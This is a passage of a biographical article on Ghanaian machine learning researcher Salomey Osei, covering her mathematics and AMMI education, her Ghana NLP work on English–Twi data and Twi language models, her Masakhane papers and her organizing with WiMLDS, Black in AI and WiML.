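# Salomey Osei: Ghanaian machine learning researcher and community organizer

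## What did Salomey Osei study, and how did Osei come to machine learning?

Salomey Osei is a Ghanaian machine learning researcher who first trained as a mathematician in Ghana and Cameroon. She worked on software for African languages with two volunteer groups, Ghana NLP and Masakhane. In October 2021, she began a doctoral fellowship in Spain on machine learning for transport. Her profile on OpenML, a site where researchers share data sets and experiments, lists her as a research assistant at DeustoTech, a research institute of the University of Deusto.

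Machine learning means building programs that learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. To spot doubtful loans, for example, a bank's programmer could write a rule that refuses anyone with two missed payments. With machine learning, the programmer instead gives the program records of thousands of past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit the outcomes. This process uses mostly linear algebra, calculus and probability, so a mathematician who enters the field already has much of the necessary background.

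Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computing that handles human language, such as translation and text analysis. Most of it now relies on machine learning, which needs examples. A translation program typically learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. A language with little digital text or labelled data is called low-resource, however many people speak it. In *AfriSenti* (2023), a paper on sentiment analysis, Sebastian Ruder, Osei and many co-authors wrote that Africa has over 2,000 languages, 75 of them with at least a million speakers each, but that there was still little NLP research on African languages. Salomey Afua Addo, a Ghana NLP volunteer who shares Osei's first name, explained the shortage in Artificial Intelligence Association Ghana's *Interview with Salomey Addo, A Ghanaian NLP Researcher*. Addo said that few African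 texts are digital, that collecting and cleaning them is slow and expensive, and that local specialists are scarce. Addo also saw little interest among businesses and governments in paying for the work.

### Mathematics at KNUST and in Cameroon

Almost everything on record about Osei's education comes from short institutional biographies, none of which gives the whole sequence. The fullest, an undated University of Deusto staff profile titled *Salomey Osei*, lists a Master of Philosophy (MPhil) in Applied Mathematics from the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) in Kumasi, Ghana; an MSc in Industrial Mathematics from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of postgraduate centres; and a place in the 2019/2020 Ghana cohort of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI), an AIMS programme.

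Osei's first degree was a Bachelor of Science in Mathematics, also from KNUST, according to *The Accra Team*, a page on the organizers of the Accra chapter of Women in Machine Learning and Data Science (WiMLDS), an international network. The page doesn't list a year, but Osei had presumably finished the degree by 2017, when the AIMS course began, since AIMS teaches postgraduates.

Osei studied at AIMS Cameroon, whose alumni profile, *Salomey Osei*, places her in the 2017–2019 batch of its co-operative education ("co-op") master's, which combines coursework with a long period in industry. In 2018 the AIMS network had six centres, in Rwanda, South Africa, Senegal, Ghana, Cameroon and Tanzania, and received about 6,000 applications a year for 250 places on its existing master's programmes, according to Facebook's *African Masters in Machine Intelligence* (2018).

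The program lasts 18 months. According to AIMS Cameroon's *Co-operative Education Program*, students take 10 months of courses from visiting international lecturers, supported by resident tutors, then intern with a partner organization for 6 to 8 months, and then complete a research dissertation. AIMS selects students for their background in mathematics, leadership potential and commitment to giving back to their communities. Classes are small. Nine students, three of them women, graduated from the 2018–2020 cohort, the one after Osei's.

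For their industrial mathematics projects, co-op students at Zenithe Insurance worked on statistical models of outstanding claims and on predicting which customers would leave. Other projects dealt with malaria and HIV at a regional hospital, a chatbot for the Douala Chamber of Commerce, and telecommunications problems. For the telecommunications problems, students used neural networks (programs built from layers of simple adjustable calculations) and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A co-op student could therefore encounter machine learning well before enrolling in a machine learning degree. Whether Osei did is unknown, because none of the profiles includes the host of her internship or the subject of her dissertation.

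Sources name the degree differently. Deusto's page lists an MSc in Industrial Mathematics, and the WiMLDS page lists a Master of Science in Mathematics. According to AIMS Rwanda's *Co-operative Education Program*, the co-op route leads to the AIMS Master's in Mathematical Sciences. These are almost certainly the same degree, since AIMS Cameroon calls its co-op course a master's programme in industrial mathematics.

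AIMS Rwanda describes the co-op programme as fully funded, and the Mastercard Foundation, a charity set up by the payments company Mastercard, probably funded Osei. The University of Deusto and AIMS Cameroon both name Osei as a recipient of the foundation's scholarship, but neither specifies the degree. Two similar cases suggest it was the AIMS master's. Yolande Ebong, another graduate of the Cameroon co-op course, was a Mastercard Foundation Scholar, and Deborah Dormah Kanubala, later Osei's classmate in Ghana, received the scholarship in September 2017 to study at AIMS in Senegal.

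### The undated MPhil

The MPhil is the hardest degree to date, because only Deusto mentions it and gives no dates. The biography WiMLDS posted while Osei was studying at AMMI lists the KNUST bachelor's degree and the master's from Cameroon but no MPhil. The simplest explanation is that Osei had not yet finished it. This is weak evidence, since the biography is only five sentences long and its writer may have omitted the degree.

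A second master's degree at KNUST during the AMMI year would not have been unusual. Deborah Kanubala, a member of the cohort, dates both an MPhil in Applied Mathematics at KNUST and the AMMI degree to 2019–2020 in *Kanubala CV*. Kanubala describes the KNUST course as a research master's in mathematical finance and machine learning, so its content overlapped with AMMI's. Neither this CV nor the March 2021 papers that list KNUST as Osei's affiliation show when Osei took the KNUST degree. Authors list an affiliation while they are enrolled or employed, and sometimes after they have left.

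### The African Master's in Machine Intelligence

AMMI was Osei's first programme explicitly in machine learning. In July 2018, AIMS announced it as a one-year intensive master's in partnership with Facebook and Google, and opened it in Kigali, Rwanda, that autumn (AIMS, 2018). Murray MacKay, in *How a Masters programme in machine intelligence is closing an African tech gap*, called it the first dedicated master's degree in machine intelligence in Africa. Facebook committed $4 million over several years and promised teachers from its laboratories in New York, California, Montreal and Paris.

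Moustapha Cissé, who also headed Google's research centre in Accra, founded and directed the programme. Cissé argued that it was needed because the people then advancing the field were few and unrepresentative of the world, and researchers' backgrounds strongly influence which problems they choose. For example, someone who has never needed software in Twi, a major language of Ghana, is unlikely to start by building it.

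AIMS Ghana's *African Master's in Machine Learning* dates the programme's start in Ghana to 2019, so Osei's cohort was apparently the first there. The University of Ghana awarded the degree. By August 2021, close to 200 students had graduated from AMMI as a whole, according to AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)* (2021).

The WiMLDS page lists Osei as a holder of "the Google and Facebook scholarship". This was probably the standard funding for students at AMMI rather than a prize, since AIMS Ghana describes the course as fully funded and Kanubala lists the same scholarship on her CV.

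According to AMMI's 2019/2020 course list, students began the ten-month program with a bootcamp in programming tools and basic models, then reviewed linear algebra, vector calculus, matrix decomposition and probability. Much of this would have been familiar to someone with Osei's degrees. The students then studied the main branches of machine learning, including deep learning (neural networks with many layers), Bayesian inference, reinforcement learning, optimization and computer vision, which had two courses. They finished the year with a supervised project.

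NLP had three courses, more than any other area of application. One covered how to represent words and sentences as lists of numbers, and unsupervised learning, in which a program finds structure in unlabelled text. Another went from language modelling, the prediction of the next word, to machine translation with transformers, the type of neural network behind most later language systems. The third covered question answering and chatbots. Unsupervised methods are especially appealing for low-resource languages because those languages lack labelled data, and Osei went on to lead the work on these methods at Ghana NLP. No source connects that role to the AMMI courses, though the timing fits.

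### A thesis on finance

In a profile published on 21 March 2021, AIMS Cameroon described Osei, its former student, as "currently wrapping up" an AMMI thesis on machine learning with applications to finance. It last modified the profile on 19 June 2023 but evidently did not update that sentence, because Osei had moved to Spain by October 2021. If the wording was accurate on publication, she was still working on the thesis well after the 2019/2020 year ended. Kanubala's AMMI thesis also ran past that year, with dates of 2020 to 2021. Deusto later calls Osei an alumna of the cohort, which implies that she finished.

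The title, supervisor, data and results of Osei's thesis are undocumented. Her classmates' work at least shows why finance was a natural route from mathematics to machine learning. Kanubala listed credit scoring, the loan problem described above, as her interest on the WiMLDS page. Her CV also includes two theses on option pricing, one in mathematics and one in machine learning.

A European call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price *K* on a fixed date. If the share trades at *S* on that date, the option pays *S* − *K* when *S* is above *K*, and nothing otherwise. Its fair price today is the average payoff over possible futures, using suitably adjusted probabilities and discounting for interest. At AIMS in Senegal, Kanubala worked on two classical ways of computing such prices. Finite difference methods solve the equation for the price step by step on a grid, and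 Monte Carlo simulation averages the payoffs from many random price paths. At KNUST, Kanubala applied machine learning to the same contracts. In this approach, a neural network learns from many examples of priced options to compute a contract's value directly from its terms. Because the problem is the same, a student who knows the mathematics can judge whether the network's answers are any good.

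Finance seems to have been Osei's main ambition at that stage, though nothing links Osei to option pricing or credit scoring in particular. In the WiMLDS biography, Osei hopes to become one of the few researchers in machine learning applied to finance, then gives the translation of African languages, "especially Ghanaian languages", as a further interest. Her long-term aim was to lecture at a university in Ghana. The emphasis had shifted toward NLP by the time of the Deusto profile, which lists NLP before finance in describing Osei's earlier work and mentions only NLP publications.

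### Osei's own account

Osei has published little about why she made the move. The closest she comes is *Journey into Machine Learning and Data Science Part 1*, a blog post for the Accra chapter of WiMLDS, dated 16 March 2024 on Hashnode. In it, she looks back at a 2020 panel discussion and describes, in the third person, how the organizers came together. Kanubala met Osei during the master's at AMMI, and both decided to "give back to the community" after Cissé encouraged them to pass on what they knew.

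That account covers how Osei came to organizing, and it begins after she had already chosen machine learning. The rest of the post follows the panellists' careers. In the sequel, *2. Journey into Machine Learning and Data Science Part II*, Osei reports that she took over as moderator and asked the speakers which obstacles they had met and how they had overcome them. Their answers fill the post, and Osei did not add one of her own. Her reasons for choosing her degrees therefore have to be inferred, although the order of the degrees is well supported.

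### Salomey Osei and Salomey Addo

Readers may mistake the 2020 interview with Salomey Afua Addo for one with Osei. The interviewer calls Addo only "Salomey", and like Osei, Addo volunteered at Ghana NLP. The two also co-wrote papers and have similar educational backgrounds. Addo names the University of Ghana and AIMS Ghana as places of study, while Osei attended AMMI at AIMS Ghana, and the University of Ghana awarded her degree from the program.

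KNUST and AIMS Cameroon are better for telling Osei and Addo apart, since Osei studied at both and Addo mentions neither. Addo was also a core team member of Artificial Intelligence Association Ghana and a data scientist at Medscreen Missions Ghana, a charity working in poor areas. No profile of Osei lists either post. The views in the interview on mentoring for women in data science and the lack of money for African NLP are also Addo's.

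## What did Osei help build for Ghanaian languages?

Osei worked on Ghanaian languages with Ghana NLP, an open-source volunteer group also called NLP Ghana or GhanaNLP. In March 2021, the group published three papers: one on an English–Twi parallel corpus, one on language models for Twi, and one on the group's aims. Osei is the second of 27 authors on each.

In its founding statement, Ghana NLP pointed out that Google Translate offered several African languages, often with poor results, but no Ghanaian ones. Researchers had studied Ethiopian, other East African, southern African and some Nigerian languages in some depth, but the founders knew of no such work on Ghanaian languages. They planned to collect better training data, adapt existing methods to small data sets and build working tools, such as a translator for Twi, Ewe and Frafra. They expected to start with Twi because of its number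 of speakers. The statement is undated but describes a 2020 conference as upcoming, so the group existed before that conference.

Paul Azunre, who has written a book on adapting language models to new tasks, co-founded the group and is its main public voice. In *NLPGhana*, a keynote for the Black in AI workshop, he argued that African NLP was repeating the neglect it had suffered. Landmark studies covered widely spoken languages such as Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic and Zulu, and left languages with fewer speakers to the "Future Work" section.

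*NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2021), a six-page workshop paper, introduces some of Ghana's main languages, describes the state of NLP in the country and argues that Ghana NLP's work is needed. The group aims both to develop modern language tools and to get people to use them. Later evidence supports the complaint that Ghanaian languages are neglected, but also shows that some are neglected more than others. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), updated with searches from July 2026, found 36 core studies. Only a handful dealt with languages outside Akan, although Ghana has 73 living indigenous languages. Ghana NLP's own 2021 corpus and models have the same focus on Akan, covering only Twi.

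### Osei's role and unsupervised learning

Osei's OpenML profile, which lists her at the University of Deusto, also describes her as "research lead of unsupervised methods for Ghana NLP". She joined OpenML in October 2021, but the profile gives no dates for the role. *NLP for Ghanaian Languages* confirms that the group's researchers had an unsupervised methods team, alongside teams for supervised methods and evaluation. The group had more than 100 volunteers at the time. The paper doesn't name the team leaders, so the evidence for Osei's title is her own profile.

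Supervised methods need examples that people have labelled, such as sentences marked as positive or negative. Unsupervised methods learn from plain text. A program can hide a word, guess it from the words around it and check the guess, repeating this millions of times without further human work. Twi had very little labelled data, but it had a Bible translation and a large archive of religious magazines online.

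The exercises also teach a program to use context. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (Azunre, Osei and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Twi word *so*, which means "big" in *ɔkraman no so paa* ("the dog is very big") and "on" in *ɔkra no da mpa no so* ("the cat is sleeping on the bed"). Telling the two meanings apart helps a program fill in missing words around *so*.

The group had first tried a simpler unsupervised method called fastText, which gives each word one list of numbers, whatever the context. Other researchers had already tested it on Twi by translating 353 pairs of English words and checking whether the pairs that people judged similar also had similar numbers. They scored 0.388, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ghana NLP trained on a larger but messier collection of text and reached 0.421, a modest gain. Unsupervised learning reduces the need for labelled data in training,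 but testing the results still took translators and human judgements.

### The English–Twi corpus

Translation was harder to do without human labour because the usual training method needs sentences paired with their translations. Ghana NLP released the *ENGLISH-AKUAPEM TWI PARALLEL CORPUS* on 10 January 2021, with support from AI4D, a fellowship for African language data sets, and described it in a paper that March. Akuapem is the older literary standard of Twi. More people use Asante Twi in daily life, but speakers of the two understand each other.

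The English sentences came from Tatoeba, a public website of example sentences and their translations. The team used an existing English-to-Twi model from the University of Helsinki to draft a translation of each. Ten of the group's researchers who were fluent in Akuapem Twi then received 5,000 drafts each, 50,000 in all, in shared spreadsheets.

Each researcher scored drafts from 1 to 10. They rewrote drafts that scored below 8 and kept those that scored above it, and a second person checked those that scored exactly 8. The researchers earned $1 for every 50 sentences, while professional linguists charged about $1 per sentence. After two months the researchers had finished about half. The result was 25,421 pairs. At those rates, checking them cost about $500, compared with about $25,000 for professionals.

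The drafts needed checking. For example, the Helsinki model translated "I've gotten better" as *M'ani agye yiye*, which is grammatical but is about being happy, as in *M'ani agye papa* ("I am very happy"). A Twi speaker changed the translation to *Meho atome*, which formed a usable pair with the English sentence.

Most sentences had only one checker, and some errors got through. In entry 86, the Twi given for "turn on the gas" means "keep an eye on the gas". The team found this mistake after the release and wrote that the corpus needed further revision.

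The group collected a separate set of 697 sentence pairs for testing. Volunteers translated randomly chosen English sentences through an online form over two months, and native speakers and linguists corrected their translations, often fixing misused special characters. The group considered these translations better than the corrected machine drafts because people wrote them from scratch. In the data set's readme, Azunre, Adu-Gyamfi and colleagues recommended them for testing translation in both directions.

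The team then trained the Helsinki model further on the 25,421 pairs, which took 2 hours and 20 minutes on one rented graphics processor. On the 697 test sentences, its score rose from 0.694 to 0.720. The measure was BLEU, which compares a program's translation with a human one:

BLEU = *b* × *p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ × *p*₃^*w*₃ × *p*₄^*w*₄

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the program's output that also appear in the human translation, *p*₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. The factor *b* lowers the score of translations that are too short. Normally each weight *w* is 0.25, so word order strongly affects the score. Ghana NLP set *w*₁ to 0.58 and the other weights to zero, which reduces the formula to *b* × *p*₁^0.58. A translation with all the right words in a scrambled order would get a perfect score.

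The exponent also makes the scores look higher. Leaving aside *b* and a small-sample correction, 0.720 corresponds to about 57% of words matching, and 0.694 to about 53%. The improvement is still meaningful because the team scored the model the same way before and after training. Testers also reported fewer badly wrong translations. Two other English-to-Akan systems from 2021 scored 0.17 and 0.18, but Issaka and colleagues, who list all three results, warn against using them to rank the systems because the studies used different test sentences and settings.

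### ABENA and BAKO

The language models are closer to Osei's own area, because the group trained them on unlabelled text. They turn a Twi sentence into numbers that reflect its meaning, not into another language, and other programs can use those numbers to judge sentiment or find names, for example. Azunre and colleagues presented them as the first transformer models of this kind for Twi.

ABENA ("A BERT Now in Akan") adapts Google's multilingual BERT, a model trained on text in over 100 languages. None was Ghanaian, but one was Yoruba, a Nigerian language from the same broad family as Twi, so the team expected some of that training to carry over. They trained the model further on the Twi part of JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. This part is mostly in Akuapem Twi and supplied more than 600,000 training samples. Training took 35 hours on one graphics processor.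 The team then continued training on about 25,000 samples from the Asante Twi Bible to get an Asante version. They also made smaller versions of both models.

The team trained BAKO ("BERT with Akan Knowledge Only") from scratch on Twi text alone. They found JW300 too small to train BERT this way, so they used a version of RoBERTa, a related design, with less than half as many adjustable numbers. It is unclear whether ABENA or BAKO is better, because no standard test for Twi existed. The paper reports only how well each model did on its own training exercises, which differed between the two.

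As a demonstration, the team wrote 20 short Twi sentences, half positive and half negative. One of the negative ones says that Sister Akosua's food isn't good. They used one of their models to convert the sentences into numbers, then gave a simple classifier 14 of them with labels and had it label the other six by finding the most similar examples. Over many random splits, it labeled five or six of the six correctly (83% to 100%). Random guessing would do that well about 11% of the time, so the consistency across runs is more persuasive than any single result, though every run used the same 20 sentences. The team called the results "very promising" and said that a larger test was needed.

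Larger tests were much harder. In a 2023 competition to classify Twi tweets as positive, negative or neutral, a team using a newer Twi model placed 14th of 30, scoring about 64% on F1, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken labels.

The religious training text also biased ABENA. When the team had a model complete "This presented a difficult problem for ___" in Twi, its top five suggestions included Adam and Satan. Ghana NLP warns users about this bias in capital letters on ABENA's code page. The team hoped to reduce it by training the models further on the English–Twi corpus, whose sentences are mostly about everyday matters.

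### Osei's share of the work

*Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* lists Osei directly after Azunre, with KNUST and NLP Ghana as her affiliations. In NLP papers, being listed second often reflects a large contribution, but volunteer groups vary in how they order names. None of the three papers includes a statement of who did what, so Osei's share of the work is unknown.

The order of names is weak evidence of what Osei contributed to the corpus. The January data set lists ten authors, with Osei fifth. The paper about it came two months later and lists 27, with Osei second. She may have done more in between, perhaps on the writing, or the group may have used one author list for all three papers, since the order is the same on each. Ten people checked the machine drafts, but nothing identifies them as the ten people listed on the data set.

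As lead of unsupervised methods, Osei probably helped build ABENA and BAKO, though there is no source for this. She submitted *NLP for Ghanaian Languages* to a public preprint server on 29 March 2021, and a revised version followed three days later.

### Ghana NLP after 2021

The group has since expanded beyond Twi. Adu Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues (2026), in *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora*, describe 41,513 sentence pairs in five languages, published in March 2026 with funding from Google. Twi has 14,875 pairs, Ga 11,652, and Fante, Kusaal and Ewe about 5,000 each. Osei is not among the paper's seven authors, four of whom also worked on the 2021 papers. Her profile from October 2021 is the latest evidence that she had a role in the group.

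The new corpora also reverse the earlier method of correcting machine-made Twi. Paid translators started from text in the Ghanaian language and wrote the English themselves, which should give more natural Twi. Paying translators also addresses a problem that Azunre still described in a 2025 interview, The Labari Journal's *Paul Azunre Is Building AI for Ghanaian Languages*, where he said the biggest challenge was the lack of money to pay contributors consistently.

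The team dropped candidate sentences that had fewer than four words or began with a pronoun, which excludes much of ordinary conversation. "I've gotten better", for example, would be too short in either language. The pronoun rule seems to have had exceptions, since the paper's Twi sample translates as a sentence beginning with "They". The paper's stated rejection rate is 32.1%, but the team kept 41,513 of 90,000 candidates, so it rejected about 54%.

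Adu Gyamfi and colleagues call the 2021 corpus "pioneering" and credit it with laying the groundwork for later Twi collections. Several of them helped make it, so they are partly judging their own work. Azunre said in *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre* that Meta had built on the group's open Twi data for NLLB, its multilingual translation model. He also called Meta's results for Ghanaian languages "really poor", though he has a competing product, the translation app Khaya, which he said over 100,000 people had used.

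The 2021 corpus is still larger than two Twi and Akan collections that other researchers released in February 2026. *A Bilingual Corpus for Twi-English Translation* (2026) has 16,085 pairs, and *Akan–English Maternal Health Parallel Text Corpus for Machine Translation* (2026) has 20,101. The newer collections add medical and casual language that the earlier corpora mostly lacked. ABENA and BAKO became dated sooner, since by 2024 other researchers had released models that covered 517 African languages, including Twi.

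## What part has Osei played in research communities?

Osei co-authored two early papers from Masakhane, an African-led grassroots research community for NLP in African languages. Between 2020 and 2023 she also helped organize groups and workshops for women in machine learning, Black researchers and people working on African languages.

Masakhane began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. *Masakhane* (2020), a paper from that March, lists the group's three goals: to build a community of African NLP researchers, to create data and tools, and to find ways of working together remotely that other communities could copy. The members listed their names in random order, "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order". Osei is not listed, and her earliest documented work with the group dates from October 2020.

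### The participatory translation study

That work was *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020). Osei's University of Deusto profile lists her as a co-presenter at Findings of EMNLP, which almost certainly refers to this study. Findings is a peer-reviewed sister publication of EMNLP, a major NLP conference, according to InstaDeep, an AI company that employed two of the co-authors. The paper lists its authors in reverse alphabetical order by first name, so Osei's place near the top doesn't indicate how much she contributed.

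Nekoto and colleagues argue that low-resource languages lack both data and people to work on them. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the main NLP conferences were African. For a pair like English and French, existing texts make translation software possible, and the software leads to more translations, which in turn improve it. That cycle hardly starts for a language like Fon, which had 2.2 million speakers and no Wikipedia articles in May 2020. Researchers who can't read a language struggle to find texts in it or to notice a bad translation.

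The group responded by involving speakers in every stage of the research, including the choice of questions. Anyone could join, whatever their training, and nobody had a fixed role. Members met by video every week, talked on Slack and voted on agendas. Tutorials showed beginners how to train a translation model on Google Colab, a service that runs programs on Google's computers. Someone who joined hoping to translate school materials could learn to train a model and then advise on which texts to collect. Experienced researchers from abroad acted as mentors and learned about the languages in return.

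Masakhane grew to over 400 participants from at least 20 countries in about a year. In a voluntary survey in February 2020, 37 members described their backgrounds. Most were undergraduates, and not all studied computer science. About 86% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, though members who had benefited were probably more likely to respond.

Some members created new data. Nigerian participants translated their own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament worked with a programmer to retrieve parliamentary texts that were public but hard to extract.

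The main product was a set of 46 benchmarks, each a trained translation model with a published score for others to beat. Thirty-three participants contributed them, choosing the languages they cared about. According to the paper's text, the benchmarks cover translation from English into 39 African languages, but its list of scores includes only 33, several of them twice, and Twi is not among them.

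Most models were trained on JW300, the religious collection that Ghana NLP also used. To test them on other subjects, 11 volunteers corrected about 700 machine translations in nine languages over ten days, often with help from family or friends. Some of the sentences came from TED talks and others from a 39-item survey about COVID-19. The table gives the survey results. BLEU is the standard version, scored from 0 to 100, and the last column is the average number of edits the volunteer made per word of the corrected translation.

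| Language | Training sentences | BLEU, religious test | BLEU, COVID-19 survey | Edits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | 1.11 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.29 | 3.03 | 0.98 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.07 | 15.43 | 0.92 |
| Hausa (first volunteer) | 333,845 | 41.11 | 26.96 | 0.71 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 0.85 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 0.09 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.84 | 31.31 | 0.53 |

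Nekoto and colleagues concluded that the religious test usually made the models look better than they were. The Dendi volunteer made more edits than there were words in the final text. The real drop may be larger than the table shows, because a volunteer who starts from the machine's sentence tends to keep some of its wording, which raises the survey score.

Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data but very different survey results. The authors attribute this mainly to Igbo's many dialects, because the model mixed them while the volunteer had to settle on one. Correcting the Igbo text also meant working out how to type accented letters without a suitable keyboard, and whether to borrow English words such as "data". Another possible reason is that some volunteers corrected more strictly than others. Only Hausa had two volunteers, and they agreed only modestly on which sentences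 were good, although their overall BLEU scores were nearly equal.

The authors describe the whole project as an experiment on whether participation helps research on low-resource languages. They judge it by the number and variety of people, languages and results, and by those measures it did well. However, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a small paid team would have built better models.

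### MasakhaNER

Osei's second Masakhane paper was about named entity recognition, the task of marking names in text. Given a sentence about the Emir of Kano honouring a man called Zhang who has spent 18 years in Nigeria, a program should mark Kano and Nigeria as places, Zhang as a person and "18 years" as a time. Search tools, spell-checkers and chatbots use this. Programs built for English can fail on African languages because, for example, Amharic script has no capital letters and the ten languages in the study spell "Nigeria" in six different ways.

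*MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) introduced labelled news text in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. Its second author, Jade Abbott, co-founded Masakhane. Osei is the last of 61 authors, with AMMI as her affiliation, and the paper doesn't describe her contribution. Nothing suggests that she supervised the project, as the last author does in some fields. She probably wasn't an annotator either, since native speakers labelled news from their own regions and none of the ten languages is mainly Ghanaian.

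Between two and six volunteers per language marked people, places, organizations and dates in about 26,700 sentences in total, and all of them became co-authors. The group trained them with an existing guide and held workshops where they could discuss disagreements. Agreement between their final labels was at least 0.96 out of 1 for every language, partly because of these discussions. For the four languages with a perfect score, the two people labelling each word had instructions to settle their differences.

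Adelani and colleagues scored programs with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of marked names that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of real names that the program found):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A program that finds 60% of the names and is right about 90% of those it marks scores 72%.

A neural network with no earlier language training averaged 69.2% across the ten languages. The basic version of XLM-R, a model already trained on text in 100 languages, averaged 79.0%. First training XLM-R further on unlabelled text in each language, much as Ghana NLP had done to make ABENA, gave the best average, 82.6%. With this method, Hausa reached 91% but Wolof only 68%. Multilingual BERT, the model behind ABENA, scored zero on Amharic because its training text did not include the script. All the programs the group analysed did worse on long names, with scores falling by roughly 20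 points on names of more than three words.

The strongest evidence for the value of the volunteers' work comes from a test of whether labels in one language could replace labels in another. For six of the languages, the group measured how well the language model XLM-R identified people, places and organizations after training on different data. It averaged 37% after training on about 14,000 labelled English sentences, 53% with about 1,900 sentences in Hausa, a nearby African language, and 77% with sentences in the target language itself.

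### Later work and use of the data

Researchers now use MasakhaNER to test large language models, the type of program behind chatbots. *Where Are We?* (2025) includes it in a survey of data sets for evaluating such models on African languages. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses six languages from an expanded 2022 edition to examine what information models store internally. That edition covers 20 languages, including Twi and Ewe. Osei's documented credit is for the original ten-language edition.

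She continued to work with Masakhane's researchers after 2021. She co-authored AfriSenti, the 2023 paper on sentiment analysis, with several of them. The publication index Rankless also links her to a paper at Interspeech 2022, a conference on speech technology.

Masakhane has become an established part of the field. It has organized yearly workshops on African NLP since 2020, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), and now has a hub that funds other projects. One of these projects presented a labelling tool for mobile phones and a guide to creating data sets at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos in August 2026, according to Masakhane African Languages Hub's *AfricaNLP Playbook & Annotation Platform* (2026). The shortage of usable data that the 2020 study described persists, although some raw material exists. Abdulmumin (2026), who co-organized a Masakhane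 workshop in Lagos, reported that one media organization in Kano holds more than 16 terabytes of material.

### Organizing for women and Black researchers

Osei's longest-running organizing role is with the Accra chapter of WiMLDS. She founded it with Deborah Kanubala and Aseda Addai-Deseh, a data scientist. Osei writes in her blog post that the other two had discussed the idea at a Deep Learning Indaba in Kenya before she met Kanubala. Kanubala said in ESCALATOR's *Exploring Communities of Practice* (2024) that the chapter started in August 2020. It holds at least one online meeting a month on data science or careers, and about 90% of its invited speakers are women or from other underrepresented groups. The speakers at its first event, the panel that Osei helped moderate, included Sara Hooker and Nyalleng Moorosi, both then at Google.

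Black in AI is an international group that runs workshops and mentoring for Black researchers. Black in AI (2020) lists Osei as an organizer of its fourth workshop, held online on 7 December 2020 alongside NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The workshop included research talks, posters and an hour of mentoring discussions. Osei is also one of six people named on the page for the following year's workshop, NeurIPS's *Black in AI Workshop* (2021).

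She also received a Black in AI grant, according to a March 2021 AIMS Cameroon profile, which gives no amount or purpose. Black in AI is known for grants that help researchers travel to conferences. The group reported in *BAI's NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025) that these grants totaled over $2 million for more than 600 people in eight years. It paused both the grants and the NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

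Women in Machine Learning (WiML), a separate organization from WiMLDS, aims to increase the number of women in the field and help them succeed, mainly through a yearly workshop at NeurIPS. Osei is one of 12 people on the NeurIPS page for *WiML Workshop 3*, part of the December 2021 event. Her Deusto and OpenML profiles both list her as a WiML co-organizer, but her own task is not on record. The organizers split that year's event into four online sessions for different time zones. In the third, participants moved between small tables every 15 minutes to ask senior researchers about subjects such as AutoML, PhD funding and finding collaborators (WiML, 2021).

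Her next two known events were about African languages. In 2022, she and Bonaventure Dossou, a co-author on both Masakhane papers, hosted *Building NLP for African Languages*, an online social with talks and a panel at ICML, another major machine learning conference. On 8 September 2023, she helped organize an NLP workshop at the Deep Learning Indaba with Adelani, several others and the Masakhane community. Adelani taught the method behind MasakhaNER there, in a practical session on labelling names and training a model.

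Osei was also a mentor for ProjectX, a climate competition organized by the University of Toronto AI group, and attended the virtual Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where young mathematicians and computer scientists meet winners of their fields' top prizes. The only source for both activities is AIMS Cameroon's profile, which gives no year for either. Both must have happened before the profile was published in March 2021, unless AIMS added them later.

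### Osei's aims and public views

In her 2020 biography for Black in AI, Osei says she wants to "help bring African languages to the NLP map" and to apply machine learning to finance. The biography also describes her as passionate about mentoring students, "especially females in STEM", and gives lecturing as her long-term goal. Her Deusto profile also lists mentoring and lecturing as goals.

According to the 2020 biography, Osei had submitted her KNUST MPhil thesis by late 2020 and was already a team lead at Ghana NLP. It also says she was wrapping up her AMMI thesis, in almost the same words AIMS Cameroon used the following March. AIMS Cameroon may have reused an older text, so she could have finished the thesis sooner than its profile implies.

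Osei has left little public comment beyond these biographies and her two blog posts. The Masakhane papers make the case for research led by speakers of African languages, but she is one of dozens of authors. Paul Azunre of Ghana NLP made a sharper argument in his keynote at the Indaba workshop she helped organize. He said that careful data collection by local communities produces smaller and better models than those of big technology companies. He also said that exaggerated claims by companies such as Meta harm these communities, but it is not known whether Osei shares his views.

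## What did Osei do at the University of Deusto, and was Osei a DeepMind scholar?

Osei was a doctoral fellow at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, Spain, where her project was on automated machine learning for transport. The fellowship was partly funded by the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which support the training and mobility of researchers. It is unclear whether she has finished the doctorate. No known source names her as a DeepMind scholar.

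### The fellowship

Osei's fellowship was part of 6i-DIRS, a programme of the Deusto International Research School. The University of Deusto's flyer *A growing attractive collaborative ecosystem for boosting impact driven research careers* lists the six i's as international, interdisciplinary, intersectoral, impactful, innovative and inclusive. The money came from an EU grant and contributions from other institutions.

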